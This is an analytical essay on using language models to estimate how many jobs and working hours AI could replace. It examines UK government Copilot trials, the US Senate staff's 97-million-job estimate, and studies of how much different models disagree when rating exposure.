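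The Department for Business and Trade examined its own 1,000 Copilot licences more carefully in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). The department gave about 30% of them to randomly chosen staff and the rest to volunteers, then asked everyone to keep a diary of their Copilot tasks for a week. About a third did so. It calculated the saving on each task as the time the user thought the task would have taken without Copilot, minus the time it took. If someone discarded the output, or did the task only because Copilot was available, the department counted the time spent as a loss, so ten minutes spent on an unused image counted as −10.

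With these corrections, the department found small time savings on most kinds of task, with the largest on written work. Scheduling and image generation took longer with Copilot. The department found no evidence that the savings had raised productivity, and colleagues without licences hadn't noticed any improvement. This doesn't rule out a gain, since the department had no proper comparison group for output. Researchers also watched people do set tasks, to avoid relying on self-reports, but six Copilot users and five other staff were too few to measure an average effect with any confidence.

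*An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial*, by Arzilli, Lynch and Page, estimated that Copilot saved staff at the Department for Work and Pensions 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. According to Markson's *Copilot trial* (2026), the six-month trial covered 3,549 staff in central office roles but left out jobcentre workers.

The UK government's *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* reports recorded hours from a much smaller exercise, in which researchers carried out a literature review with and without AI tools. The work took 117.75 hours without AI and 90.5 with it, a saving of 23%. AI cut the analysis phase by more than half, from 34 hours to 15, but revisions rose from 18.25 hours to 27. A single comparison can't establish a typical saving, but this one shows that an estimate based on one task can overstate the saving on a whole project.

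A civil servant with a 37-hour week works 444 minutes a day, which puts the daily figures on a common scale:

| Source | Minutes a day | Share of working time | How obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tony Blair Institute, all staff | 89 | 20% | GPT-4's estimates, with full use of AI |
| Government Digital Service | 26 | 5.9% | Users' own estimates |
| The same, allowing for inactive users | about 21 | 4.8% | Adjusted from the survey and usage data |
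| Department for Work and Pensions | 19 | 4.3% | Estimate for eight routine tasks |

The institute's figure is more than three times the largest result from the trials. The comparison is partly unfair to the institute, which assumed full use of every kind of AI, including custom software and robots, while the trials tested one general office tool on people still learning it. But the comparison also favors the institute, because the trials mostly involved desk workers, for whom its method predicts unusually large savings (46% for administrative jobs in private companies, according to its November report).

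The trials therefore make the estimate a poor guide to what a department could expect from buying licences in 2024, though they don't refute it as an estimate of what AI might eventually save. Timing people on a wide range of tasks, with and without AI, would give better evidence. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, has piloted such a study, using tasks based on O\*NET and a sample chosen to represent the UK workforce.

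### Eight models score civil service jobs

*AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues, 2026) shows how much estimates of this kind can depend on the choice of model. The researchers extracted 2.7 million tasks from 283,484 UK Civil Service job adverts and had eight models from different companies estimate what share of each task current AI could perform.

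The models' scores agreed only moderately, at 0.687 on a measure where 1 means identical scores. Their rankings of the tasks agreed somewhat better, with an average correlation of 0.76. The scores differed most for junior administrative and clerical work, where about half the models gave scores near zero and half gave high ones, depending on whether they treated the task as needing a person to be present. The Tony Blair Institute found some of its largest savings in administrative work, so another model could have produced a very different total.

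Ledingham and colleagues also rescored 10,000 adverts with older versions of two models. The older versions scored about 0.1 lower on the scale from 0 to 1 and ranked the jobs differently. The correlation between old and new scores was 0.54 for Meta's Llama and 0.36 for Amazon's Nova, compared with 0.68 between two current models from different companies. Some of this change may be justified, since the prompt asked about current AI and AI had improved. Either way, an analyst can't assume GPT-4's 2024 ranking of jobs still holds.

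Fifteen specialists in AI tools for the civil service scored 71 of the tasks. Their agreement with one another was only 0.361, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even so, the average of the eight models' scores had a correlation of 0.894 with the average of the specialists' scores. This counts against Bender's comparison with a Magic 8 ball, at least for newer models and for ranking tasks. It doesn't establish how much time AI saves, because the specialists' scores were also estimates.

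The adverts also show a weakness in using O\*NET for British jobs. Ledingham and colleagues' scores averaged 0.53 for the tasks O\*NET lists for economists, but 0.39 for the tasks in 2,818 adverts for government economists. The gap was much smaller for human resources managers and lawyers. Profession and grade together explained only 4% of the variation in task scores, so an average for an occupation can be badly wrong for a particular post.

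In the second year after ChatGPT's release, a typical group of jobs with an exposure score one standard deviation higher had about 10% fewer advertised posts than otherwise expected. Ledingham and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove AI caused the fall.

They also multiplied salaries by exposure and got £7.5 billion of a £21.1 billion wage bill, which they describe as exposed work and "not realized savings". When they had a model redesign 10,000 of the jobs, the model filled most of the freed time with routine reporting and monitoring. Managers might choose better uses for that time, but a government that filled it this way would not save on wages.

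## The 2025 US Senate staff estimate of 97 million jobs

The Tony Blair Institute had GPT-4 estimate hours, then assumed that the government would cut posts to match. Fifteen months later, US Senate staff calculated job losses directly from a model's ratings, without estimating hours. They worked for the Democratic minority on the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP), led by Senator Bernie Sanders. Their report, *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), estimated that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs within ten years, including 47% of truck drivers, 64% of accountants and 89% of fast food and counter workers. Sanders used the estimate to argue for a 32-hour week, a tax on robots and stronger unions.

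### From 15,638 ratings to 97 million jobs

The staff started from O\*NET's list of 867 occupations and found detailed tasks for 774 of them, for a total of 15,638 tasks, or about 20 per occupation. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to sort each task into one of four categories for the next ten years: AI technology could not automate it, could automate it with a human in the loop (a person who supervises or approves the work), could partially automate it, or could fully automate it. The staff defined AI technology to include automated machines as well as software.

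Like the OpenAI team in 2023, they gave the 11,905 core tasks twice the weight of the 3,733 supplemental ones when they combined the ratings into a score for each occupation. They then converted each score into a percentage of employees displaced and calculated the total:

jobs lost = sum over all occupations of (share of employees displaced × employment in 2023)

Rinehart (2025) puts the US workforce at 170 million in *Senator Sanders’ AI Report Ignores the Data on AI and Inequality*, a response from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank. The staff's predicted loss of 97 million jobs is 57% of that number.

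The staff's multiplication is correct where outsiders can check it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Food and Beverage Serving and Related Workers* gives 3,734,100 fast food and counter workers in 2023. The staff's estimate of 3,310,372 lost jobs is 88.65% of that, which rounds to the published 89%.

The staff never explain how they turned a score into a percentage, but the unrounded figure suggests a method. To the nearest job, 3,310,372 is 125/141 of the occupation's workforce, and 141 is 3 × 47. The staff would get such a fraction if they scored the four answers 0, 1, 2 and 3, used task weights that added up to 47 for this occupation, and treated the fraction of possible points earned as the share of workers displaced. The truck driver row fits the same pattern. Its 1,031,940 lost jobs are exactly 7/15 of 2,211,300, which is a round hundred like the bureau's other employment figures. Two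 rows don't prove that the staff used this method, but it is the simplest one that fits.

The example below shows how such scoring would affect a shortened version of the fast food job. Its three core tasks come from Irvine Valley College's *Fast Food and Counter Workers*, a careers page based on O\*NET. The fourth is an assumed supplemental task, and the ratings are invented.

| Task | Weight | Rating | Points |
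|---|---|---|---|
| Communicate with customers about orders and complaints | 2 | Partially automated | 2 |
| Accept payment and make change | 2 | Fully automated | 3 |
| Scrub and polish counters and equipment | 2 | Human in the loop | 1 |
| Stock service stations | 1 | Fully automated | 3 |

The job scores 2 × 2 + 2 × 3 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 15 points out of a possible 21, or 71%. Applied to the whole occupation, that is about 2.7 million lost jobs, although AI could do only two of the four tasks alone. Counting just those two would give 3/7, or 43%. An occupation in which every task is "partially automated" would score 67% and be counted as losing two-thirds of its workers, even though AI couldn't complete any of its tasks alone.

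The staff also appear to have counted the combined workforce of home health aides and personal care aides twice. They list 1,574,601 lost jobs for home health aides (40%) and 973,098 for personal care aides (25%), so each row implies a workforce of about 3.9 million. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* treats the two groups as a single occupation, and a workforce of 3,961,900 reproduces both rows to the nearest job under the scoring described above. The mistake is easy to make, because *Data sources for Home Health Aides*, on O\*NET's careers site My Next Move, also lists combined figures for home health aides alone. Together, the two rows imply that 64% of these workers lose their jobs, although neither group scores above 40%. The overcount is between 1.0 and 1.6 million jobs, depending on how many workers belong to each group.

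That is less than 2% of the total and wouldn't change the headline. But the staff published only 20 of their 774 rows, which add up to 32.3 million jobs, so nobody outside the committee can check the other two-thirds of the 97 million for similar errors. The staff named the model and the task database and explained the weights, but they left out the exact prompt, the number of times they ran it and any comparison with human ratings.

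### From a task to a lost job

Even a perfect score for how much of a job AI could do would not settle how many people lose their jobs, because employers decide what to do with the time saved. One possible rule is proportional: if AI can do 64% of the work, 64% of the workers go. Another is that employers use the first half of the savings to fill vacancies, shorten queues and improve service, and cut posts only beyond that point. An occupation with a score of 50% or less would then lose no jobs, one at 75% would lose half and one at 100% would lose them all. Applying both rules to the published percentages gives very different results:

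| Occupation | Published percentage | Jobs lost, proportional rule (millions) | Jobs lost, savings beyond half (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast food and counter workers | 89% | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Customer service representatives | 83% | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Accountants and auditors | 64% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Heavy truck drivers | 47% | 1.0 | 0 |
| All 20 published rows | | 32.3 | 14.6 |

If the unpublished occupations shrank by the same proportion, the national total would fall from 97 million to about 44 million. There is no particular evidence for either the 50% threshold or the proportional rule.

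GPT-4.1 could not have supplied the missing information, because the staff asked it only what technology could do. A simple formula shows what else they needed:

jobs remaining = jobs today × (1 − a × u) × (1 + g)

Here a is the share of the work that AI could do, u is the share of that work that employers hand over to AI, and g is the growth in demand for the work. The Senate calculation in effect sets u to 1 and g to 0. Suppose a is 57% for the whole economy, employers hand over half of that work, and demand grows by 10% over the decade. The loss is then about 36 million jobs. If demand grows by 40%, there is no loss. These values are invented, but setting u to 1 and g to 0 is also a guess.

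Adoption depends partly on cost. A machine that can scrub counters has to be cheaper than a worker, and the median fast food and counter worker earned $14.65 an hour in 2024. An MIT study described by Fortune (2025) did consider cost, and found that AI was already capable and cheap enough to do work equal to 11.7% of the US labour market. The study concerns AI as it was in 2025, so it can't refute a forecast for 2035, but it shows that researchers can use real data to assess cost.

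The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 3,946,500 fast food and counter jobs in 2033, 6% more than in 2023, mainly because it expects a growing population to keep eating out and ordering in. This is also a forecast, and could be badly wrong if restaurant robots become cheap. But the staff don't mention it, and an analyst who predicts an 89% fall should explain why the official projection is for growth.

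The estimate also leaves out any new jobs AI might create. In the Fast Company article *The US could lose 100 million jobs in the next 10 years*, Sullivan (2025) objects that AI may create hybrid roles in which people work alongside it. The staff argue that AI could take the new jobs too, and cite research finding that automation removed more jobs than it created between 1987 and 2016. That is a reason to expect few new jobs, but it doesn't justify the calculation's assumption that there will be none.

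Automating tasks doesn't always eliminate a job. Sullivan points out that a task taking up 10% of a worker's time might resist automation and save the job. That depends on whether the employer can pool the remaining work. If AI handles 83% of the questions at a large call centre, a manager can give the rest to a much smaller team. A café with one person at the counter still needs that person, even if only 11% of the work is left. In a hospital that is short of nurses, time saved on records would probably go to patients. The Tony Blair Institute excluded short-staffed professions from its estimated savings for a similar reason, whereas the Senate staff counted 1.3 million registered nurses as replaced.

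### How a changed question reorders the jobs

The staff cite the 2023 OpenAI scores as research they built on, but the 2023 raters judged only time savings from language-model software, so manual work scored zero. The staff asked GPT-4.1 what any AI technology, including robots, could automate within a decade.

This produces a very different order from the 2023 rubric. In the Senate table, labourers who move freight by hand score 81%, above accountants at 64%, and janitors score 61%, above software developers at 54%. Under the 2023 rubric, the order of both pairs would almost certainly reverse, because lifting boxes and mopping floors count as unexposed while much of accounting and programming counts as exposed. Both lists supposedly show which jobs AI threatens, but a legislator planning retraining would start with warehouses and kitchens using the Senate list and with offices using the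 2023 one.

The careers site CareerFitter lists the 2023 score for home health aides as 0.08, compared with a median of 0.36 across 923 occupations. The Senate staff's figure for aides is 40%, compared with 57% for the whole workforce. The two scales measure different things, but aides are below average on both, even though including robots raised their score a great deal.

The staff sorted the published table by the number of jobs lost, not by score. This favours large occupations, so personal care aides appear among the top 20 with a score of only 25%.

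### How the number spread

The staff clearly disclose ChatGPT's role in the report. They write that they "asked ChatGPT about job displacement", and they label both tables of results "ChatGPT's prediction". The title mentions AI, automation and nearly 100 million jobs, but not ChatGPT.

*Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*, the press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, gives the total as "up to 97 million". It mentions the "ChatGPT-based model" only in the next sentence, as the source of the percentages for fast food workers, accountants and truck drivers, which makes it less clear that the total also came from the model. "Up to" also presents the figure as an upper limit, although the staff calculated a single estimate, not a range.

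Most early news stories mentioned ChatGPT, but not in their headlines. Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* describes a "ChatGPT-based analysis" but omits the staff's warnings about uncertainty. The Hill's *Almost 100M jobs could be lost to AI, automation* explains that staff asked the chatbot for predictions, but also says that more than 3 million fast food and counter workers "will be replaced". It calls the 20 listed occupations the most affected, although they are the ones with the most predicted job losses. The Daily Beast's *Bernie Sanders Warns AI Could Eliminate More Than 100M Jobs* overstates the figure in its headline, but the story correctly says "nearly 100 million" and credits ChatGPT. Fore (2025), *100 million jobs could be wiped out from the U.S. alone*, attributes the warning to Sanders in its headline.

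Sanders dropped the attribution to ChatGPT when he cited the estimate. In remarks from a Common Dreams story, reproduced in Information for Practice's *As big tech oligarchs wage war on workers* (2025), he said his report had found that nearly 100 million jobs could be lost, and that he feared "it may be an underestimate". According to the Congressional Record (2026), he told the Senate on 25 February, within five months of the report, that he had released "a well-researched report" with this finding. He repeated the percentages for truck drivers, accountants and fast food workers without mentioning ChatGPT. In the same speech, he announced he would introduce a bill to ban new AI data centres.

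After that, he seems to have relied on the figure less. It does not appear in his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), published a month after the speech, or in his op-ed *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*. The op-ed instead cites a Stanford study that found falling employment among young workers in exposed jobs, which is better evidence for his case because it is based on observed employment. By September 2026, he was warning of "tens of millions" of lost jobs, according to IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Warns AI Could 'Eliminate Tens of Millions of Jobs'* (2026). That phrase is vague enough that it could be true even if the estimate were far off. He had also used it in his op-ed *AI must benefit everyone, not just a handful of billionaires* (2025), on the day the report came out.

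### The critics and the staff's own caveats

In *Bernie Sanders' misguided AI jobs panic*, published the day after the estimate, the economics writer James Pethokoukis (2025) criticized the step from tasks to jobs. He reads the method as assuming that if AI could do 60–70% of a job's tasks, 60–70% of the workers would lose their jobs. He calls the method "fuzzy" and admits he could be wrong. The fast food row suggests he was nearly right, but the staff probably also gave partial credit for tasks AI couldn't fully do, which makes the assumption even harder to defend.

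Pethokoukis also uploaded the report to ChatGPT, asked whether the method was sound and got a harsh answer. That answer is weak evidence against the report if chatbot opinions are too unreliable to use for the labour market. His stronger point is that automating a task more often changes a job than eliminates it.

Rinehart is more polite and commends the staff for their "pioneering use of ChatGPT", but he argues that they ignored the costs and benefits firms weigh before adopting a tool and how employers reassign tasks afterwards. He also notes that a small change of method once moved estimates of jobs at risk from 47% to 9%, a larger difference than the one between the two conversion rules above.

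Rinehart's comparison with normal turnover is less convincing. He calculates that Americans leave or lose 480 to 720 million jobs in a typical decade, so 100 million would be at most about a fifth of the total. But most people who leave a job are replaced, and the Senate staff were predicting jobs that nobody would fill. Pethokoukis's figure of nearly 2 million jobs eliminated each month, or about 240 million over ten years, is a better comparison, though employers typically create more than that. Losing 97 million jobs would be alarming if the usual new jobs failed to appear, but the staff's calculation can't show whether they would.

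Critics on the left objected for different reasons. In *Bernie Sanders Falls for Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom*, Muldowney (2025) supports the shorter week and the robot tax but complains that the staff used ChatGPT "instead of using any real data" and interviewed no workers. The complaint about data is slightly overstated, because the task lists and employment figures are real. The complaint about interviews is fair, because fast food workers could have told the staff which tasks machines had already taken over and what happened to the people who used to do them.

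Scherer, in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, goes further, arguing that one should "never use LLMs when formulating public policy" because they produce plausible text without regard to truth. This is too sweeping, since the average of eight models' ratings in the British civil service study closely tracked the average of specialists' ratings. But both groups were judging what AI could do at the time. Nobody can check GPT-4.1's answers about 2035 until then, and agreement with specialists would not justify turning task ratings into an estimate of lost jobs.

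The staff anticipated some of these problems, writing below their results that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and that the analysis reflects "all the inherent limitations of ChatGPT". They describe it as "one potential future in which corporations decide to aggressively push forward" with artificial labour. That last caveat is the most useful because it reveals the assumption that employers will automate nearly everything they can. But the staff did not calculate results for any other scenario, and they reported their results to the nearest job. If they had published totals for slow, moderate and aggressive adoption, journalists would have had to choose a scenario to quote.

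## The same scoring rules applied by different models

The Tony Blair Institute and the Senate staff each used one model, so their readers can't tell how much of the result came from the jobs and how much from the choice of model. Researchers can separate the two by giving the same tasks and rubric to several models, as Yin and colleagues did for American jobs and Henseke and colleagues did for British ones. Both teams found that the estimated level of exposure depends heavily on the model, but their results differ on whether the ranking of jobs does too.

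### Three newer models and the 2023 rubric

Yin and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 apply the rubric from *GPTs are GPTs* to the same O\*NET tasks, and compared their scores with GPT-4's originals. According to a summary by Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, the newer models agreed on only 57% to 73% of task labels, and mean exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51. The Financial Times reports that Gemini gave the lowest scores and Claude the highest. For example, GPT-4 originally rated economists 10% exposed, while GPT-5 rated them just over 50% and Claude 80%.

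Two ranges quoted from this study are easy to confuse because both end at 51%. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, the share of the average job's tasks that AI could affect ranges from 14% to 51% across models, while the share of occupations rated high-risk ranges from 3% to 51%. Yin's own column for IZA World of Labor instead gives 14% to 51% as the share of occupations with "high direct exposure", and the Financial Times also treats it as a share of jobs. The paper's abstract confirms Northwestern's version, because it reports a 3.6-fold divergence in mean exposure, which matches the range from 14% to 51%, whereas the share of high-risk occupations differs about 17-fold.

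These means are probably averages of alpha, the 2023 measure that counts only what a chatbot could speed up by itself. According to the Financial Times, GPT-5's scores were on average roughly twice GPT-4's. GPT-4's average on beta was 0.33, and twice that is 0.66, higher than even Claude's average. On alpha, GPT-4 counted 14% of tasks as exposed, and twice that is 28%, which is within the range of the means. If the means are averages of alpha, the disagreement is less surprising, because GPT-4 and the human raters of 2023 also agreed much less on alpha than on the other measures. The distinction between a chatbot alone and one with extra software has also changed since 2023.

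A large gap between the shares of tasks that two models label as exposed also limits how often they can agree. If one model labels 51% of tasks as directly exposed and another labels 14%, they must differ on at least 37% of tasks, so they can agree on at most 63%. The lowest agreement in the study, 57%, is not far below that limit.

Lund and colleagues report that the models disagreed most about supervisors and jobs that mix mental and physical work, while ratings of purely physical or purely linguistic work were stable. Claude rated everyone from chief executives to factory floor supervisors as highly exposed, whereas Gemini rated the same jobs very low. The models also disagreed about accountants and advertising managers. Such disagreement could arise over a supervisor's task of assigning shifts, which a rater could count as exposed because a chatbot can draft the rota, or as unexposed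 because the crew will only accept the decision from a person. Eight models disagreed about junior clerical jobs in the British civil service for much the same reason.

Lund and colleagues suggest that supervisory and mixed jobs depend on judgement and relationships, which a task list leaves out. That is plausible, but physical and purely linguistic tasks may simply be easier to score with this rubric.

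Part of the increase since GPT-4 may reflect real progress in AI. Yin partly attributes the newer models' higher scores to their training data, which included more information about what AI can do. But GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 all came out in 2025, so progress can't explain much of the 3.6-fold gap between their scores.

### How the rater changed an employment estimate

Yin and colleagues then used each model's scores in a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares how an outcome changed over time in a more exposed group and a less exposed one. The difference between the two changes is the estimated effect, provided the outcome would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups.

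In the analysis of individual workers, the size of the estimated effect varied 2.4-fold with the choice of model. In the analysis of counties, GPT-4's original scores gave a negative effect on employment, while Gemini's gave a positive one.

Switching the model that rates exposure to AI can reverse the estimated effect on employment, even when the employment data stay the same. Suppose employment falls by 2% in a county full of call centres, rises by 3% in a county full of corporate headquarters and stays flat in a farming county. One model rates only the call centre county as highly exposed. Employment in the other two counties rises by 1.5% on average, so the estimated effect is −2 − 1.5 = −3.5 percentage points. A second model also rates managers as highly exposed, which moves the headquarters county into the exposed group. Employment in that group rises by 0.5% on average, compared with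 zero in the farming county, so the estimate becomes +0.5 percentage points.

The change of sign, unlike the difference in averages, shows that the models ordered the counties differently. If one model's scores were another's multiplied by 3.6, a standard regression would give a coefficient of a different size but the same sign. Adding a constant to every score wouldn't change the sign either. The difference in ordering fits Yin's comment, quoted by Northwestern University, that the models' job rankings "barely correlate with each other".

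Yin's column overstates the result in saying that exposure predicted employment gains under one of the models. The abstract describes the positive county estimate as statistically insignificant, so the data are compatible with no effect or even a small loss. A researcher would report job losses using one model's scores and no clear effect using another's, which is still a serious problem for a study that uses only one of them.

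In a companion paper, Yin and Burhan Ogut found that the choice of AI platform used to produce an exposure measure can shift employment estimates by 42% to 93%.

### Nine raters and one set of British jobs

Henseke and colleagues used a larger panel of models and found much more agreement about rankings. They paired each of 44 general work activities, from reading long documents to using physical strength, with 25 groups of occupations, for 1,100 combinations. Three versions of Gemini, five OpenAI models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Luna, and the Chinese model GLM 5.2 rated the combinations. The researchers weighted the ratings by how important British workers said each activity was in their own jobs.

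The models' rankings correlated at 0.74 to 0.92, yet the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%. The average scores differed much less, from 0.29 to 0.46. A cut-off exaggerates differences in average score when many jobs score close to it. For example, if scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.29 puts about 2% of jobs above 0.5, and an average of 0.46 puts about 34% there. An average about 60% higher therefore gives about 17 times as many "highly exposed" jobs.

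The rankings are most reliable for broad groups. Workers in higher-skilled occupations ranked 37 percentile points above those in lower-skilled ones, and the gap was at least 31 points in every model. The rank of a single occupation is less certain. Media professionals came third of 78 occupations overall, but individual models placed them anywhere from 1st to 15th. Every model placed the bottom three occupations, basic jobs in storage, processing plants and construction, among the lowest eight.

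About three-quarters of the variation in the ratings came from differences between the 1,100 combinations, and a quarter came from the raters. Of that quarter, 11% came from differences between companies, such as Google and OpenAI, 17% from differences between model versions, and 72% from how a particular model judged a particular combination. An analyst therefore can't correct for the choice of model just by knowing that one company's models tend to score high.

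### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Henseke and colleagues set out the possible errors in an equation. For a given combination of task and occupation:

rating = true exposure + shared bias + rater-specific deviation + noise

True exposure is what the index should measure, and shared bias is the error common to every model. A rater-specific deviation is a model's systematic tendency, which other models from the same company or of the same version may share. Noise is anything specific to one model's rating of one combination, including the randomness in sampling its answer.

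In the invented example below, three models rate a task with a true exposure of 0.40:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True exposure | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Shared bias | +0.15 | +0.15 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Rater-specific deviation | +0.12 | −0.09 | −0.06 | −0.01 |
| Noise | −0.03 | +0.02 | +0.04 | +0.01 |
| **Rating** | **0.64** | **0.48** | **0.53** | **0.55** |

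An analyst sees only the bottom row. Averaging almost eliminates the rater-specific deviations and the noise because some are positive and some negative. It doesn't reduce the shared bias, so the average is 0.15 too high, and Model B's rating alone is closer to the truth. Running Model A many times would remove at most its noise of −0.03. Its rating would then settle at 0.67, which is more stable but further from 0.40.

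Adding more models doesn't reduce the shared bias either. If the models' separate errors are independent and typically about 0.12, averaging nine models reduces that to 0.12 / √9 = 0.04. With a hundred models it would be about 0.01, but the average would still be 0.15 too high.

Averaging does make the ranking much more repeatable. Henseke and colleagues put the reliability of a single rating at 0.75 and that of the nine-model average at 0.96, where 1 is perfect. A standard formula connects the two figures:

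reliability of the average = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of raters and r is the reliability of a single rater. With r at 0.75, nine raters have a combined reliability of 6.75 / 7, or 0.96. Three raters already reach 0.90, so an analyst gets most of the benefit from the first few models. But this reliability measures only whether another panel would produce a similar ranking. A bias that all the models share makes them agree, so it raises the reliability without making the ranking more accurate.

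The harm from a shared bias depends on the form the bias takes. If every model overrates every task by 0.15, the ranking of tasks stays correct and only the headline counts are wrong. If the models overrate tasks that get a lot of publicity, such as writing code, and underrate obscure ones, the ranking is wrong too. That error would also affect the results of a regression that uses the ranks.

Henseke and colleagues have some indirect evidence that the bias isn't unique to language models. The British index correlates almost equally with the human and the GPT-4 ratings from *GPTs are GPTs* (0.758 and 0.753). If language models shared a distinctive way of misreading tasks, the index should have matched the GPT-4 ratings more closely than the human ones. This is only partly reassuring, because the OpenAI team had adjusted GPT-4's prompt to fit human labels, so the two sets of ratings are not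 independent. The human raters may also have shared the inflated expectations of AI found in the models' training data.

### Pay, vacancies and the standard error

Henseke and colleagues ran each of their labour market analyses nine times, once with each model's ranking of occupations by exposure. They used ranks because the exposure levels varied so much between models. Each estimate compares two occupations an interquartile range apart, roughly the 29th and 81st percentiles of exposure in the pay data.

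They also needed a way to report nine answers as one without hiding the disagreement. They averaged the nine estimates and combined two sources of uncertainty with a formula that the statistician Donald Rubin developed for missing data:

total variance = average sampling variance + (1 + 1/m) × variance of the estimates across the m raters

The standard error is the square root of the sum of two terms. The first is the sampling variance, which reflects the limited amount of labour market data. The second is larger the more the nine models' estimates differ. If all nine gave the same estimate, the second term would be zero, leaving the usual standard error.

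| Outcome since 2022 | Average estimate | Range across nine models | Standard error | Share of variance from rater disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | −0.020 | −0.023 to −0.018 | 0.007 | 5% |
| New vacancies | −0.137 | All negative | 0.033 | 92% |
| New vacancies, allowing for home working | +0.094 | −0.015 to +0.167 | 0.069 | 98% |

The estimates are in log points, and for small values 0.01 is about 1%. The pay result means that the pay advantage of more exposed occupations was about 2% smaller in 2023 to early 2026 than in 2022. An analyst using any one of the nine models would have reported much the same figure. But the advantage had already shrunk by about 2.7% between 2017–19 and 2022, mostly before ChatGPT existed, so the result doesn't show that AI held down pay.

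The vacancy result is much less stable. The scores from all nine models again give the same direction of effect, with employers posting fewer new vacancies in more exposed occupations, by about 13% on average. But exposed jobs are mostly ones that people can do from home, and exposure has a correlation of 0.82 with the share of people working from home across occupations. The fall might therefore come from changes in remote work after the pandemic. When the researchers adjust for remote work, the estimates are positive and significant using scores from seven of the models, but small and negative using those from Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o.

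The published figures imply that sampling error alone would give this last estimate a standard error of only about 0.01, because the data include more than a million combinations of occupation, district and quarter. An estimate of +0.094 would then look almost certain to be positive. But the nine estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.065. Including that variation brings the total variance to 0.01² + 10/9 × 0.065², or about 0.0048, and the standard error to 0.069, which makes the result statistically indistinguishable from zero. A researcher who used only one of the seven models would have reported with confidence that vacancies grew in exposed occupations.

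Disagreement between the models matters more once the analysis allows for home working. All the models rate desk jobs as more exposed than manual ones, and that difference produces most of the pay result. Allowing for home working removes most of the difference, so the estimate then depends on finer distinctions between occupations, on which the models disagree.

The vacancy analysis also shows that agreement among raters is not enough to make an estimate reliable. All nine rankings gave a negative estimate until the researchers controlled for home working, because they all overlap heavily with it, and using more models would not have uncovered the problem.

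Henseke and colleagues call their use of Rubin's formula a heuristic. The nine models are not a random sample of all possible raters, so a 95% interval calculated this way isn't guaranteed to cover 95% of the results other models would give. The panel also has no version of Claude, which gave by far the highest scores in Yin and colleagues' study. For these reasons, Henseke and colleagues report the full range beside every pooled figure.

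### Why another rubric produced close agreement

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink knew of Yin and colleagues' results and tested their own index for the same problem. The index concerns training through reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trying a task repeatedly and receiving a score. The model first decides whether the task requires a human body, such as washing dishes. If so, the task scores zero. Otherwise, the model rates eight features from 1 to 10, including whether software can simulate the task and whether someone can verify the result. The average rating becomes a score from 0 to 100:

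score = (average rating − 1) / 9 × 100

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink had Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 score nearly 18,000 tasks. The correlations between models ranged from 0.868 to 0.898 for tasks. They were higher for occupations, at about 0.97, because errors on single tasks partly cancel out within an occupation. The models' average scores were also close.

These correlations look stronger than they are because the main model gave 43.9% of tasks a zero for needing a body. The models agreed about 94% or 95% of the time on whether a task needs a body, which is fairly easy to judge. If two models agreed that often but gave unrelated scores to the tasks that don't need one, with an average of 52 and a standard deviation of 15, the correlation across all tasks would still be about 0.75. The reported figures are higher, so the models must also agree to some extent about office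 work, but the zeros probably account for much of the correlation.

The same effect appears when this index is compared with the 2023 scores. Across all tasks, its occupation scores have a correlation of 0.912 with GPT-4's beta and 0.854 with the human version. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink leave out the tasks that need a body, these correlations fall to 0.379 and −0.102. This comparison is between two rubrics rather than two models, but it shows that including physical tasks can greatly raise an overall correlation.

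*The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), which analyses 750 million Chinese job advertisements, also found that models agree closely. Fourteen models scored the job requirements and tasks, and the reliability of a single model was 0.81 for exposure to language models. This indicates closer agreement than a correlation of the same size, because the measure also falls when some models give consistently higher scores than others. For the other qualities scored, reliability ranged from 0.57 for "human complementarity" to 0.92 for manual skill, so the models again agreed most about physical work.

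The contrast with Yin and colleagues could come from the summary statistic, the models or the rubric. The statistic matters a great deal in general, as the British results show, but it can't explain the whole contrast, because Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's models also had similar averages, and Yin and colleagues' models differed on rankings as well as levels.

The choice of models probably explains part of the gap. Claude gave the highest scores in Yin and colleagues' study, and neither Henseke and colleagues nor Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink used it. Leaving Claude out wouldn't close the gap, though. If the averages are alpha scores, GPT-5's would be about 0.28, still twice Gemini's.

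The best evidence is a test in which changing the rubric affected the ranking more than changing the model did. Henseke and colleagues had a model apply the original 2023 rubric, which requires a single label, and compared the result with the same model's ratings under their new rubric, which asks for a probability on every label. Agreement between the two sets of ratings was only 0.57, lower than between any two of the nine models under the new rubric. The average score under the original rubric was 0.54, above the nine models' range of 0.29 to 0.46 under the new one. The 2023 rubric also requires a larger time saving, but raising that threshold alone left the rankings in close agreement (0.90), so the threshold can't be the main cause of the difference.

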